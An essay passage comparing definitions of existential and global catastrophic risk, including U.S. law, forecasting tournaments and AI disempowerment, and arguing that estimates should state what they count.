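Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022 with support from both parties, as Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks*. The U.S. Code now defines "existential risk" as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", and "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

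Under the Act, a permanent world dictatorship would be a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one. The Act doesn't require extinction to be premature, though this makes no practical difference to a government. It also doesn't specify whether successors count.

It also defines a third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", much more loosely, as threats that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" or significant harm to human civilisation. On a literal reading, a cyberattack that could bring down the American power grid would qualify, although nobody expects it to kill everyone. An official could truthfully say the country faces an "existential threat" in this sense without believing there is any existential risk.

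Under the U.S. Code's *Report required* section, the government must publish expert estimates of cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote the first assessment at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and used "existential risk" to mean human extinction. The law's wording suits this task because officials don't have to decide what a good future would look like. However, the estimates of existential risk exclude permanent disasters that people survive, so officials would have to look for those under global catastrophic risk.

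### Survival, capacity and agency

Sienicki and Sienicki propose a middle course for risks from AI. They would ask separately whether any members of *Homo sapiens* survive, whether civilisation keeps or can regain enough capacity for a viable future, and whether people keep meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. They count a permanent loss on any of the three as an existential catastrophe. People could be healthy and rich and still lose their influence, for example by gradually handing decisions to machines until they had no realistic way to take them back.

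Asking about each outcome separately makes estimates easier to interpret, but readers can't simply add the answers. If a forecaster gives 3% to extinction, 4% to irreversible collapse and 5% to permanent loss of influence, the chance of at least one of them could be from 5% to 12%, depending on how much the outcomes overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that estimates with different deadlines or definitions can't be combined directly.

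The proposal still requires value judgements about how much capacity is "sufficient" and which kinds of influence matter. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical threshold for either and accept that judging a loss of influence is partly a moral question. They also leave open how influence should be spread among people. If one human dictator controls everything, humans are still in charge in a sense, and the proposal doesn't say clearly whether humanity has lost its influence.

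The table compares their proposal with the other definitions on a few cases.

| Outcome | Tournament "extinction" | Tournament "catastrophe" | US law's "existential" | Ord's definition | Survival, capacity and agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plague kills 15% of people in two years and humanity recovers | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| A sudden war leaves 4,000 people, whose descendants rebuild | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
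| A human dictator takes over the world for ever without bloodshed | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| People flourish, but cruel animal farming becomes permanent | No | No | No | Depends on how much animals matter | No |
| A sudden war kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The farming case shows a gap in the three questions. They all concern humans, so a future could pass them while containing any amount of animal suffering. It could also contain any amount of suffering in digital minds, provided people were still in charge.

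Definitions of "loss of control" over AI also differ. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that only some require the loss to be permanent. They scored scenarios by severity and persistence, using economic damage as a proxy, and put human extinction at the far end of the scale. They left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain. That is understandable, but the method therefore omits one of the outcomes people most want to know about.

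### Descriptive definitions

The tournament and the Act both use what Greaves calls purely descriptive definitions. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her that these definitions might have advantages, for example when people disagree about values.

Greaves doubts that descriptive definitions do much to help discussion between people with different values. Such people can agree on which events meet a descriptive definition and still disagree about how bad those events are. An evaluative definition shifts the disagreement to which events count, since everyone agrees that anything that counts is terrible. She finds neither kind of disagreement clearly better for discussion. That seems right for philosophers, but a forecasting tournament has to pay its winners, so it needs events that everyone can recognise.

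She does think it can be useful to replace some of the evaluative language with descriptions of the cases one believes matter most. This usually narrows the definition. It also relies on the writer's beliefs about values and the world, so someone with other beliefs may think the description misses the point.

For instance, a tournament could ask for the chance that one government will rule at least 95% of the world's people for 100 years. Judges could settle that question. But a popular, democratic world federation would qualify, so a high forecast wouldn't necessarily be bad news. The question would also miss two dictatorships that had divided the world between them. And 100 years of rule might or might not be a sign of permanent lock-in.

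### A different definition for each audience

Torres compared five definitions of existential risk and tentatively concluded that scholars should choose among them according to context. Torres recommends "risks of human extinction or civilizational collapse" for the public, and suggests that a "significant loss of expected value" may work best for establishing the field as a serious academic subject.

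This advice has some merit. Most people know what extinction and collapse are, and hardly anyone outside the field would know how to use α. The advice for academic work is less convincing, because some scientific settings discourage talk of values, and a definition in terms of expected value involves more such talk than any other.

The bigger worry is that one speaker's numbers will change with the audience. A speaker might put the probability of extinction at 1%, of a collapse with survivors at 8%, and of a bloodless permanent dictatorship at 1%, and expect a quarter of the collapses to be permanent. This speaker should tell the public that existential risk is 9%, which counts extinction and every collapse. The figure would be 4% under a lost-potential definition, which counts extinction, permanent collapse and the dictatorship, and 1% under an extinction definition.

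A speaker could then switch from one meaning to another, perhaps without noticing. Following "a 9% existential risk" with Sagan's 500 trillion future lives would be persuasive but misleading, because two thirds of that 9% consists of collapses from which humanity recovers, and most of those lives would still be lived. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly worry about arguments that start with the plausible claim that AI could do serious harm and end with the much stronger claim that it could eliminate humanity.

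A pluralist can answer that this is just careless speaking, and that changing definitions is fine if the speaker announces it. Overlapping audiences weaken that answer, because journalists read academic papers and legislators read newspapers. The term is already hard to keep track of. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, collected 3,437 documents that mention existential or global catastrophic risk, and had to exclude whole groups that used the words for something else, such as a patient's illness.

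### Saying what the number counts

The simplest remedy is to state the definition with every estimate, including the outcome, the deadline, and whether the outcome has to happen by then or only become unavoidable. For example, "a 1% chance that fewer than 5,000 people will be left by 2100" is much more precise than "a 1% existential risk this century" and hardly longer.

Other people tend to leave out the details when they repeat the number. Even the 2023 AI Impacts paper discusses its results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", which omits disempowerment. Grey and Segerie report the mean answer to the 100-year version, 14.4%, as an "extinction risk". They also list well-known people's estimates of AI "doom", from below 0.01% to 99.9%, and rightly warn that "doom" can mean extinction, disempowerment or existential catastrophe.

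Reporting can also change an estimate's deadline. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him accurately, but its opening summary says "this decade", which would leave only about four years. His claim is also much stronger than the researchers' 10% median, which includes disempowerment and, in the main version of the question, has no deadline.

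A stated definition at least lets a careful reader catch such mistakes. Definitions based on lost potential or lost expected value are harder to state, because the forecaster would have to explain what makes a future good, which takes more than a sentence. Forecasters could instead give separate probabilities for extinction, a collapse lasting a thousand years, a worldwide dictatorship lasting as long, and any other outcomes people fear. Readers could then decide which of these to call existential, as long as the forecaster also said how much the outcomes overlap.
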